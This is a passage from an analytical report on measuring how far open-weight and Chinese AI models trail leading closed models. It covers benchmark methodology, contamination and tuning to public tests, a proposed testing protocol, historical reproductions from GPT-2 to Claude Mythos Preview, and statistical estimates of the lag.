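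The comparison with GPT-5 is harder to check because CAISI's table has no column for GPT-5. In CAISI's November 2025 evaluation of another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, GPT-5 scored 63% on SWE-Bench Verified, 87% on GPQA and 92% on both SMT 2025 and OTIS-AIME 2025. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 3 to 11 points higher on all four, though CAISI may have changed its set-up between the two evaluations. The eight-month verdict must therefore rest largely on tests that can't be compared directly across CAISI's two tables.

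### Objections to the method

Under a one-parameter model, the more capable of two AI models should have the better chance on every task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored higher than Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks. These leads are small, and OTIS-AIME has only 30 problems, so they could be due to chance. They still suggest that DeepSeek's deficit is in particular kinds of work, which a single rating doesn't show.

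The estimated lag also depends on how the tests are weighted. CAISI weighted its five domains equally, so ARC-AGI-2, the only test of abstract reasoning, counted three times as much as each mathematics test. Someone who cared mainly about science could reasonably weight the same results differently and find a shorter lag. The ±28 interval around DeepSeek's rating covers noise in the fit but not error from a poor choice of tests or weights.

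Other critics object to how AI researchers use IRT in general. *Position* (2025), a paper on what "capability" should mean in AI evaluation, observes that two models with the same accuracy can get different ability estimates if they fail on different questions. This happens when questions have different slopes, so the objection applies to the ECI, where each benchmark has its own slope. It applies less to CAISI's version, which uses equal slopes. There, two models that attempt the same equally weighted tasks and solve the same number get the same rating, whichever tasks they solve. The drawback is that a badly written question counts as much as a good one.

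In July 2026, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues asked in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* whether AI data suit item response theory (IRT). An exam board may have many thousands of students and a limited number of questions, whereas AI testers have few models and a great many questions. The models' abilities also tend to form clusters instead of a bell curve. The researchers simulated 18,000 combinations of conditions, based on six real benchmarks, with three IRT models and four ways of fitting them. The classical fitting methods could become unworkable on large benchmarks. The faster ones could rank AI models unreliably when there were few of them or their abilities were not normally distributed.

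CAISI fitted its scale to 35 models but doesn't name the fitting method in its reports, so outsiders can't tell how far this warning applies. The 460-point gap between DeepSeek and GPT-5.5 is large enough that it would probably remain under any reasonable method. Estimates of the exact month when an older American model matched DeepSeek are more sensitive to the choice of method. Costa, who is critical of most evidence on AI progress, cites CAISI's approach as a good example because it combines IRT with fixed agent software, token budgets, held-out tasks and costs.

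Outsiders cannot rerun held-out tests, so readers of PortBench results have to trust an agency of a government that competes with China in AI.

### False and partial matches

The simplest cause of a false match is test questions leaking into the training data. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a test on its own, but has memorized the answers to a quarter of the questions from its training data. It scores 25% plus 60% of the remaining 75%, or 70%. The rise from 60% to 70% equals about 77 points on CAISI's scale, more than a third of DeepSeek's deficit to Opus 4.6.

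Even without a leak, model makers can easily raise a public benchmark score by building practice environments that closely resemble its tasks (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026, *Are Open Models Catching Up?*). The model does learn those tasks, but the improvement may not extend far beyond them. Filtering the training data for copied questions doesn't catch this. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, says that raising a score is expensive, but that developers know much more clearly how to do it than how to make a meaningful test.

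GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, may be an example. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), it scored 75% on the public SWE-Bench Verified, close to the 79% of the older Opus 4.6. On the private PortBench, it scored 42%, compared with 60% for Opus 4.6. This suggests tuning but doesn't prove it, because the two tests also differ in ways other than secrecy.

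A model can also match another on some kinds of task but not others. Kimi K2 Thinking scored within a point of GPT-5 on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, and slightly ahead of it on SMT 2025. But on Cybench, a test of computer-security tasks, it scored 40% to GPT-5's 73.5%. CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar overall to a model six months older, but similar on cyber tasks to one only four months older. CAISI no longer included ARC-AGI-2 in its tests for that report, so GLM-5.2's overall result is not strictly comparable with DeepSeek's.

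A model's composite score can also rise while its performance on a particular measure declines. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, found that on the company's Intelligence Index, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 13 points higher than its predecessor, K2.6. K3 also answered more questions correctly on a test of factual knowledge. But when it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer 51% of the time, compared with 39% for K2.6.

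Test conditions can create a match between models or hide one. GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on mathematics without a prompt that Z.ai supplied. A model can also make up for lower ability by writing more. CAISI limits this with a budget of weighted tokens, which counts output in full, new input at 23% and all input, including reread text, at 2%. An agent that writes 200,000 tokens and reads 400,000 new ones, with 8 million input tokens in total, uses 452,000 weighted tokens, just under the limit of 500,000 for SWE-Bench Verified. Artificial Analysis instead lets each reasoning model write as much as its developer allows. Both rules are defensible. A fixed budget compares what models can do with the same number of weighted tokens, while a generous one comes closer to measuring each model's best performance.

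Long tasks magnify small differences between models. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 200-step task without an error in 13% of attempts, while one that gets each step right 98% of the time does so in under 2%. Real agents can notice and fix some mistakes, so the actual effect is smaller, but a test of single steps would give the two models almost equal scores. Evidence on long tasks is also scarcest for followers. The research organisation METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete in half of its attempts. In Costa's sample, 26 of the 27 closed models had such a measurement and none of the 35 open-weight models did.

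Everyday experience sometimes contradicts the scores too. Kimi K3 may score higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' own benchmarks, yet their firm prefers Fable for daily work. They attribute this preference partly to the software around the model, so it is weak evidence about the model itself.

### How a new set of tests moved Kimi K3.1 Pro

On October 23, 2026, Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3.1 Pro, a 3-trillion-parameter model. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* reported that it scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, ranking fourth in the world. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that it had overtaken OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

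Four days later, Artificial Analysis replaced the index with a new version. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score dropped to 46, although the model had not changed, while GPT-6 Astra scored 57 and the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58. The gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12.

Artificial Analysis had been revising the index for months. In September it dropped GPQA Diamond because the best models had mastered it, and gave more weight to held-out tests to prevent gaming. The October version removed three more tests, including one on scientific programming and one on long documents. It added FrontierCode 2.0, in which a model must change real software well enough for a project's maintainer to accept the result, and Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 research tasks. Each counts for 15% of the total. Tests with private questions or answers now made up 60%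 of the index, a majority for the first time.

Results on FrontierCode 2.0, a private test, cast doubt on the idea that Moonshot had tuned Kimi to the old public tests and that the private ones exposed this. 杨 (2026) reports in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, a Chinese news report, that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 25.5%, practically the same as Google's Gemini 4 Argon with 25.7%. An open-weight DeepSeek model beat both with 28%, though it scored only 32 on the overall index. So Kimi must have lost ground to Gemini on other parts of the index. Artificial Analysis changed the subjects, difficulty and secrecy of its tests all at once, so it is impossible to tell from the totals which change mattered most. Giving the same models public and private questions from one benchmark, matched for difficulty, would isolate the effect of secrecy.

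Harder tests alone could widen the gap, since strong models tend to get similar scores on easy ones. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026), a Chinese commentary, accepts the new verdict on similar grounds, arguing that the ability to finish complex coding and research work now matters more than answering knowledge questions. By early December, Kimi K3.1 Pro stood twelfth, with 47 points to the leader's 65. New American models caused part of this further fall in rank.

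Subtracting a score on an old version of a test from a score on a new one is also unreliable, because the difference may reflect the tests as well as the models. Raschka (2026), in *AA Intelligence Index*, therefore stores the scores from the two versions separately. Linking two versions reliably requires many models scored on both. Costa calculates that detecting a 10% change in how scores on one version translate to the other would take roughly 23 to 31 such models, but the two pairs of tests in the audit had six and seven models in common.

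Artificial Analysis introduced a second measure on the same day, the Progress Index, which tracks capability over time on one continuous scale. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that, by this measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro reached the level of an American closed model within 93 days. The same model can be accurately described as "three months behind" or "12 points behind", and the two descriptions leave very different impressions.

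### A testing protocol

A convincing test of a match would follow six rules.

1. Fix the suite, the weights and the versions of both models before running anything. Use the target as it stood on the date in question, because a company can change a model behind an API without notice. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* reports that patterns in the answers to individual questions can reveal such changes. State whether the target's safeguards are on. CAISI switched off some of them on the American models in its GLM-5.2 capability tests, so it measured more than an ordinary customer can get.

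2. Hold out a large share of the tasks, preferably written after both models finished training, and pair them with public tasks of similar difficulty. A follower that keeps up only on the public half has probably tuned to it. Even a hidden test leaks information if a developer can submit many versions and see every score. One remedy, which Stanford AIMS Lab teaches in its course on evaluation, is the Ladder algorithm. It announces a new score only when it clearly beats the previous best.

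3. Give both models the same token budget, tools and number of attempts, then repeat the test at several budgets. Let each developer supply a prompt in advance, since a generic one may suit one model better than the other. If the follower matches the target only with five times as many tokens, say so.

4. Cover several domains, including long tasks, and publish each domain's result next to the total. Release the results for individual questions where secrecy allows. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) explains that such data let others check whether a benchmark measures the intended ability or something else, such as formatting or contamination.

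5. State an equivalence margin in advance, meaning the largest deficit that would still count as a match, and require the evidence to rule out anything worse. Failing to find a significant difference is not enough, because a small test will miss most differences. Suppose the margin is 5 points, the target alone solves 10% of the tasks and the follower alone solves 8%. The follower is 2 points behind. With 400 tasks, the true deficit could plausibly be as large as 5.5 points, so the test doesn't establish a match. With 1,000 tasks and the same percentages, the plausible limit falls to 4.2 points and it does. With the 70 tasks of Terminal-Bench-Science, the limit would be about 10 points, so claims of a match on long, expensive tasks will need either wide margins or much larger tests.

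6. Report the cost of each completed task beside the score. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared them, with differences ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% dearer. Kimi K3.1 Pro used 150 million output tokens on the old Intelligence Index, against a median of 87 million for comparable models, and cost $2.11 per task. Its predecessor Kimi K3 had cost $0.94 in July on an earlier version of the index, about half as much as Opus 4.8.

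## Past reproductions and how long they took

Developers have been reproducing each other's leading models since at least 2019. The best-known attempts took between four months and two years from the public announcement of the original model to the release of one that matched it.

### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but at first published only the smallest of its four versions. It withheld the largest, which had 1.5 billion parameters, because it feared misuse, and it never published the training text. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, in *OpenGPT-2*, set out to rebuild the largest version and release it publicly. They pointed out that delaying the release would work only if such models were hard to replicate.

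The two lead authors, both graduate students, first had to replace the missing training data. OpenAI had said it collected web pages that Reddit users linked to and rated well, so the students wrote a program to gather similar pages. Four years later, people were still downloading their dataset, OpenWebText, almost 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023).

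The students released OpenGPT-2 in August 2019, six months after OpenAI announced GPT-2 and 11 weeks before it published the original model. Training used about $50,000 of cloud computing. The students compared the two models by how well each predicted standard collections of text, and the results were similar on most of them. That is a narrow test by today's standards, though OpenAI's paper also relied on it.

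Chips held the students back less than having to rebuild the data and work with the tools of the time, which were hard to use. *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, an account of another attempt, describes the documentation for Google's training chips as a confusing mess where the right instructions were often impossible to find. The tools are much better now. By May 2024, free software could retrain the smallest GPT-2 in 90 minutes on eight Nvidia A100 chips, for $20 (Willison, 2024).

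### GPT-3

OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. It had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2, and was too large for two students with cloud credits to reproduce. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, by Ben Cottier of Rethink Priorities, is the most thorough history of what followed, and traces nine models of this kind, including GPT-3. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after GPT-3, but published nothing about it for another year. The first equally good model that outsiders could obtain, Meta's OPT-175B, arrived 23 months after GPT-3.

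A rich competitor therefore caught up more than three times as fast as the public record alone would suggest. Most of the developers in between made small changes to existing methods rather than trying to copy GPT-3 exactly, and they kept the similar models that resulted to themselves. *Drivers of large language model diffusion* (Cottier, 2022) calls this approach incremental research. OPT-175B was an explicit replication, and Meta shared its weights with researchers. All of these models came from full training runs that didn't use GPT-3's outputs.

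Cottier (2022), in *The replication and emulation of GPT-3*, finds that access to compute was the biggest obstacle to replicating the model, followed by finding people with the necessary engineering skills. Publicity about what GPT-3 could do sped up other developers' efforts to replicate it. Cottier adds that the cost of replication fell a great deal in two years, because computing got cheaper and others published information and software. Even so, only well-funded companies and large collaborations succeeded.

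Meta trained OPT-175B for about two months on 992 chips and published a logbook of the engineering involved. Hardware failures forced the team to restart the run by hand at least 35 times. Research papers usually leave out such details, so each new team has to learn them again.

Models the size of GPT-3 did not always match its abilities. Meta reported that OPT-175B scored close to GPT-3 on average but worse on some tasks. BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model that an international collaboration trained on a French public supercomputer, came out in July 2022, just over two years after GPT-3. When Stanford researchers compared many models on English tests later that year, BLOOM ranked below the original GPT-3. This is unsurprising, since its training text covered 46 human languages, which left less room for English. Counting "GPT-3-sized models" therefore overstates how many developers had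 reproduced GPT-3's abilities.

### GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without disclosing its size or training data. Developers of open-weight models were still well behind its predecessor, GPT-3.5. Cloutier and colleagues compare models on a composite of four tests, scaled so that the best result on each test is 100. Meta's Llama 2, from mid-2023, averaged 40, against 76 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Llama 3.1 405B reached 86 in July 2024, and DeepSeek V3 reached 94 that December, close to the 95.5 of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

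Which of these models first matched GPT-4 depends on the test. Llama 3.1 405B was about level with it on Meta's own benchmarks, 16 months after GPT-4's release. Cloutier and colleagues see GPT-4o as a cheaper and faster GPT-4 rather than a much smarter one. If GPT-4o stands in for GPT-4, DeepSeek V3 was the first of these models to match it on their composite, after 21 months. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, so counting from that date adds seven months to either figure.

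By a third measure, Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind closed models at release. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, uses Artificial Analysis's Progress Index to find the first closed model that reached each open-weight model's score. Seventy-one days before Llama's release was May 13, 2024, the day OpenAI released GPT-4o. But Raschka's series begins in May 2024, and an older model may well have reached that score earlier, so 71 days should be read as a minimum.

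Compute seems to explain most of the wait. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens, which took $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP by the $6ND$ formula. Outside estimates for GPT-4 are around $2 \times 10^{25}$, so Meta probably used more compute than OpenAI did, and it needed time to assemble a cluster of 16,000 H100 chips. Five months later, DeepSeek V3 scored higher than Llama on the composite with about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, less than a tenth of Meta's figure. By then, a follower could use better methods in place of much of the hardware.

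### AlphaFold 2

DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. It is a useful comparison because other teams could not have distilled it at first. DeepMind presented its results in November 2020 at CASP, a contest to predict unpublished protein structures. DeepMind only outlined the method then, and did not release the code until July 2021.

By then, academics at the University of Washington had already published RoseTTAFold, which they trained on structures from the public Protein Data Bank. According to Epoch AI, they got "pretty close" to AlphaFold 2 within seven months, despite the limited information. On the CASP proteins, RoseTTAFold was more accurate than the other teams' entries but less accurate than AlphaFold 2.

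OpenFold, another academic project, took longer but reached about the same accuracy as the original. It retrained the system from scratch and finished in June 2022, 19 months after the contest and 11 months after DeepMind published its prediction code. DeepMind had not released its training code, and the academics also had to reconstruct the training data.

Compute was a much smaller obstacle than it was for GPT-3. AlphaFold 2 had trained for about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's chips. The academics mainly had to work out which design choices mattered. Unlike groups reproducing language models, they had public access to the relevant data, and everyone agreed on how to measure success.

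### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, on September 12, 2024. DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, a little over four months (130 days) later. Raschka also calculates a 130-day lag for R1 from the Progress Index.

Other estimates of the lag differ by a factor of more than five. DeepSeek compared R1 with the finished version of o1, which OpenAI released on December 5, and found them about equal in competition mathematics, with R1 slightly behind on GPQA. Counting from that release, the lag was under seven weeks. But Cloutier and colleagues found that R1 fell 12 points short on their composite for this period, which included Humanity's Last Exam. In their data, the gap closed only with an updated R1 in May 2025, eight and a half months after the preview.

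DeepSeek could not copy o1's reasoning, because OpenAI hid it from the start. R1-Zero showed that reinforcement learning alone could produce similar behaviour. Cloutier and colleagues mention that OpenAI had already published research on rewarding individual reasoning steps, and that by mid-2024 every major lab was publishing work on letting models think for longer. DeepSeek may therefore have started on the problem before September, in which case 130 days understates how long it took.

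A later revision of the *DeepSeek-R1* paper gives about 147,000 chip-hours for everything that turned the base model into R1, including the R1-Zero experiment. That is only about 12 days on 512 chips, so most of the delay must have gone into building the base model, finding a method that worked and preparing the data.

#### What R1 cost

In its technical report on V3, the base model for R1, DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Many news reports in January 2025 relied on this figure when they said that DeepSeek had made R1 for less than $6 million, but it leaves out earlier research and experiments, as the technical report states. It also leaves out R1's reasoning stages, which a later revision of the R1 paper puts at $294,000, for a total of about $5.9 million.

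The number is believable for what it covers. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which takes about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. Over 2.788 million chip-hours, that is $3.3 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP per second for each chip, about a third of the chip's theoretical maximum. Large training runs often achieve a similar fraction.

But building R1 from scratch would take more than $5.9 million, because that figure excludes salaries, failed runs, data and the purchase of chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, which would cost tens of millions of dollars to buy. If DeepSeek, like MiniMax and Zhipu AI, spent more compute on experiments than on final runs, its computing bill alone would have passed $12 million.

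Epoch AI also thinks many of the claims about how cheap R1 was are overstated. It estimates that training R1 took $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, compared with perhaps $4 \times 10^{25}$ for o1, though it calls the o1 figure speculative because it depends on the assumption that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o. A tenfold saving in compute would still be impressive, but part of it would reflect progress in methods since OpenAI trained o1's base model.

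### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make it generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. Anthropic gave access to 11 partner organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 others that maintain important software, so they could fix flaws in their software first. Most developers who wanted to reproduce the model therefore could not distil it directly.

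The UK government's AI Security Institute ran the first tests of the level a reproduction would have to match. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the hardest task completed was "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while Anthropic's next best model, Opus 4.6, completed 16.

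OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched this within about three weeks. On April 30, the institute found that GPT-5.5, which anyone could already use, was comparable to Mythos (Willison, 2026). The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of expert-level security tasks against 68.6% for Mythos Preview, a difference within the margin of error, and finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts.

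OpenAI must have been working towards the same level in parallel, so the case is better evidence of how close the two companies were than of how long copying takes.

In May, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reported on a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, against 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. With so few attempts, that difference could easily be chance. The new version was also the first model to complete the institute's other simulated network, Cooling Tower, which is harder to attribute to chance. Anthropic kept the same name for the model, so "the level of Mythos Preview" can mean either version.

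Open-weight followers took longer. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) rated GLM-5.2 as the best open-weight model the institute had tested, about level with Opus 4.6 on short tasks and with the older Opus 4.5 on simulated networks. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was also well behind, scoring 32.2% overall in a joint British and American assessment, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). That assessment, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), used ExploitBench, in which a model must turn a known flaw into a working attack.

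Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot unveiled in October and whose weights it published on November 4, did much better. In December, AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared it with Mythos 5, the June successor to Mythos Preview. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that Kimi completed an attack on a small corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts, against 2 of 10 for Mythos 5. Kimi also succeeded once on a harder version, which Mythos 5 narrowly failed to finish. The networks had no human defenders, so the results are weak evidence about attacks on a well-protected company.

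Nobody has published a comparison of Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos Preview on the same networks. But if Mythos 5 is at least as good as its predecessor, an open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview at hacking by early November, seven months after Mythos Preview was announced. Moonshot's July model was far short of that level and its October model had apparently reached it, which would put the actual date between July and October. The July and October models are almost the same size, at 2.8 and 3 trillion parameters, which suggests that better training improved Kimi's hacking ability more than extra size did.

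General ability is harder to compare because Mythos Preview has no official score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) estimates its score at 161, with a plausible range of 158 to 166, by converting from Anthropic's own version of the index. Kimi K3 got a preliminary 155.5. Anthropic's Fable 5, released publicly in June, scored 160, about the same as the estimate for Mythos Preview. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than Fable 5 on the Progress Index. It is therefore also plausible that Kimi K3.1 Pro broadly matched Mythos Preview after about seven months, although this comparison relies on two different indices and an estimated score.

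It is less clear how Moonshot got there. The restrictions blocked access to Mythos Preview, and in June the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Mythos. But GPT-5.5 had been widely available since April and Fable 5 since June, and Moonshot could have learned from either. Keeping a model private does little to stop others from distilling its abilities once comparable models are on sale.

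By the time Kimi caught up, the best closed models had advanced further. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could break into Zero Energy, the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) found that both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run.

### What sped followers up and what slowed them down

The table counts months from the target's announcement or first release. For Gopher, it counts from when DeepMind had the model rather than from when DeepMind published the results.

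| Target | Follower | Route | Months | How the match was judged | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | OpenGPT-2 | Re-pretraining | 6 | Prediction of standard texts | Missing data, poor tools |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Gopher | Re-pretraining | 7 | Language benchmarks | Compute |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | OPT-175B | Re-pretraining | 23 | Language benchmarks, near match | Compute, engineering skill |
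| GPT-3, May 2020 | BLOOM | Re-pretraining | 25 | Language benchmarks, fell short | Compute, funding |
| AlphaFold 2, November 2020 | RoseTTAFold | Training on public protein data | 7 | CASP proteins, near match | Incomplete description of the method |
| AlphaFold 2, November 2020 | OpenFold | Training on public protein data | 19 | Accuracy on known structures | Missing training code and data |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Llama 3.1 405B or DeepSeek V3 | Re-pretraining | 16 or 21 | Maker's benchmarks or an outside composite | Compute |
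| o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 or its May 2025 update | Own reinforcement learning | 4 or 8.5 | Progress Index or an outside composite | Finding the method, building a base model |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Parallel development | Under 1 | Security tests only | None |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Own training, possibly with other teachers | About 7 | Security tests, through Mythos 5 | Uncertain |

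The older reproductions OpenGPT-2, Gopher and RoseTTAFold all appeared within about seven months of their targets, and none was trained on its target's outputs, so a lag of half a year is not by itself evidence of distillation. Recent followers made much larger jumps in ability in about the same time, so distillation may have helped them, but they also had better tools, more money and strong base models to start from.

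Knowing that something works seems to help others reproduce it. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one lab succeeds, others know that the effort can be worthwhile and put more people on it. Cottier's evidence on the publicity around GPT-3 also suggests this. AlphaFold 2 may be the clearest example, since DeepMind showed that the problem was solvable months before it explained how.

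The size of this effect is hard to estimate because followers that were already close when the leader announced its model look the same as followers that the announcement inspired. GPT-5.5 was clearly already close, and some of the labs that followed o1 probably were too. Telling the two apart would require records of when each lab started work on the idea, which companies rarely publish.

A lack of compute held followers back most when the leader had just done a much larger training run, as with GPT-3 and GPT-4. Students could afford to reproduce GPT-2, and academics could come close to matching AlphaFold 2, because both models were small. With o1, the added training took little compute, but followers lacked the recipe. A delay caused by missing know-how can end suddenly, whereas a chip shortage usually takes longer to fix.

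### How famous cases mislead

A history of reproductions includes only the models that someone managed to reproduce, so it can understate how long reproduction usually takes. Suppose followers try to match ten models, match four of them in six months each, and still haven't matched the other six after two years. The average for the successes would be six months, but the median wait for all ten would be more than two years. There is little record of failed attempts, since a company has little reason to announce that its model fell short.

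Well-known models also attract more attempts to reproduce them than obscure ones. The table mostly lists the first developer to succeed out of many, so it is a poor guide to how long any particular developer should expect to need. Cottier found that only well-funded groups matched GPT-3 in the more than two years after its release, and most AI developers of the time never did.

Fame can also bias the result in the other direction. GPT-3, o1 and Mythos Preview became famous because they were unusually large steps forward, and a large step takes longer to match than a routine update. Epoch AI (2026) puts the average lag of the best open-weight models since January 2026 at four months, shorter than almost every entry in the table. That average is a backward-looking lag, whereas the table measures how long followers took to reach one particular level. The two measures can differ by months. Kimi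 K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind Fable 5.1 on the Progress Index when its weights came out, but it took about seven months to reach the level of Mythos Preview.

The choice of target can even create an apparent trend. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three periods and find that open-weight models took about half as long to catch up in each new period. In the latest, Kimi K2.6 took 4.8 months to catch up with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, down a little over 40% from 8.5 months in the previous period. They also report that OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from the same period as Opus 4.5, scored higher on their tests, and that GLM-5.2 took six months to pass it. With GPT-5.2 as the target, the fall is about 30%. Three periods with one or two targets each are too few to tell whether the time is halving, falling more slowly or just varying with which models people remember.

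## Statistical estimates of the lag

Measuring the lag at many dates or score levels makes the result less dependent on the choice of a single target. The result still depends on the capability index, how the analyst treats near-ties, and which models count as leaders and followers. These choices account for much of the spread in estimates published since October 2025, which range from about two to ten months.

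### Three ways to compute a lag

Developers release models at irregular intervals, so a follower's score usually falls between the scores of two earlier leaders. Suppose the best closed model scores 150 in January, a new one scores 154 in April, and a follower scores 153 in August. The lag is four months if counted from the closed model just above the follower's score, and seven if counted from the one just below. A straight line between the two closed models reaches a score of 153 about 2.25 months after January, which makes the lag 4.75 months.

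Analysts can also fit a trend line to each side's best models and measure the horizontal distance between the lines. If the follower's line is $\Delta$ points below the frontier's, and the frontier's and follower's lines rise by $m_F$ and $m_G$ points a year, the backward-looking and forward-looking lags in years are

$$b = \frac{\Delta}{m_F}, \qquad f = \frac{\Delta}{m_G}$$

If the frontier leads by 8 points and gains 18 points a year while the follower gains 14, the backward-looking lag is 5.3 months and the forward-looking lag is 6.9 months. The gap widens by 4 points a year, which adds 2.7 months to the backward-looking lag each year. One lucky score affects a trend line less than it affects a comparison of single models, but a trend line also takes longer to reflect a real jump.

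### Open-weight models against closed ones

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models had lagged closed models by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. It averaged how much later open models reached each ECI score, over the range of scores that both had reached. The lag disappeared for part of 2024, when Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini that September. An average of this kind tends to underestimate the lag because it leaves out scores that closed models have reached but open models have not.

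For January to May 2026, Epoch AI used a different method and found an average lag of four months. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. To allow for noise, it resampled the benchmark scores many times and refitted the index each time. A closed model counted as matched if the open one beat it in at least 5% of these refits. This test is lenient, and the average rose to six months when Epoch AI instead required the open model to have a strictly higher score.

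Kimi K2.6 shows how much the treatment of near-ties can change the estimated lag. It scored 151.6 on the ECI when Moonshot released it on April 20, 2026. The first closed model with a higher score was Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5 and came out five months earlier. If Gemini 3 Pro and the GPT-5.2 models count as near-ties, the lag is measured from February 5, when Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex came out, and falls to 2.4 months.

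Over the same period, the gap averaged 8 ECI points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has gained about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, 8 points is nearly seven months of progress, which is closer to the strict estimate of six months than to the headline figure of four.

Series based on Artificial Analysis's indices tend to give shorter lags. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) took each open-weight model that had beaten all its open predecessors on the Intelligence Index (23 out of 324) and measured the time since the first closed model with at least the same score. The lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024. It was 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and 3.4 months for GLM-5.2 in June. Raschka applied the same rule to the Progress Index.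 On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score that Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

These indices mix public and private tests, which give very different lags when taken separately. A spring 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks recorded when the first closed model and the first open-weight model passed each of a series of score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart. Open-weight models were four to six months behind on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones.

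Tuning to public tests is the obvious explanation, but the lag measured on private tests may also be somewhat overstated. To protect their questions, testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, where a faulty set-up can lower the scores. Benchmarks also tend to cover more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances of a lucky early score.

### China against the United States

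Epoch AI also compared the best Chinese model with the best American one on each day from 2023 to about the end of 2025, counting a score within one ECI point as a match. Chinese models were seven months behind on average, with a range of four to 14 months. The longest lag ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first caught up with GPT-4.

This average is twice Epoch AI's estimate for open-weight models over nearly the same period. Part of the difference comes from the rules for ties and averaging, and part from which models each estimate counts. For example, Llama 3.1 405B closed the open-weight gap in 2024 but didn't affect China's, because it was an American open-weight model.

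Nearly all the leading Chinese models now have open weights and the leading American ones are closed, so comparing open models with closed ones is mostly the same as comparing Chinese models with American ones. But some American models are open, and some strong Chinese models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, are closed. The best American open-weight model in Raschka's data, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier on December 3, almost three months further behind than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

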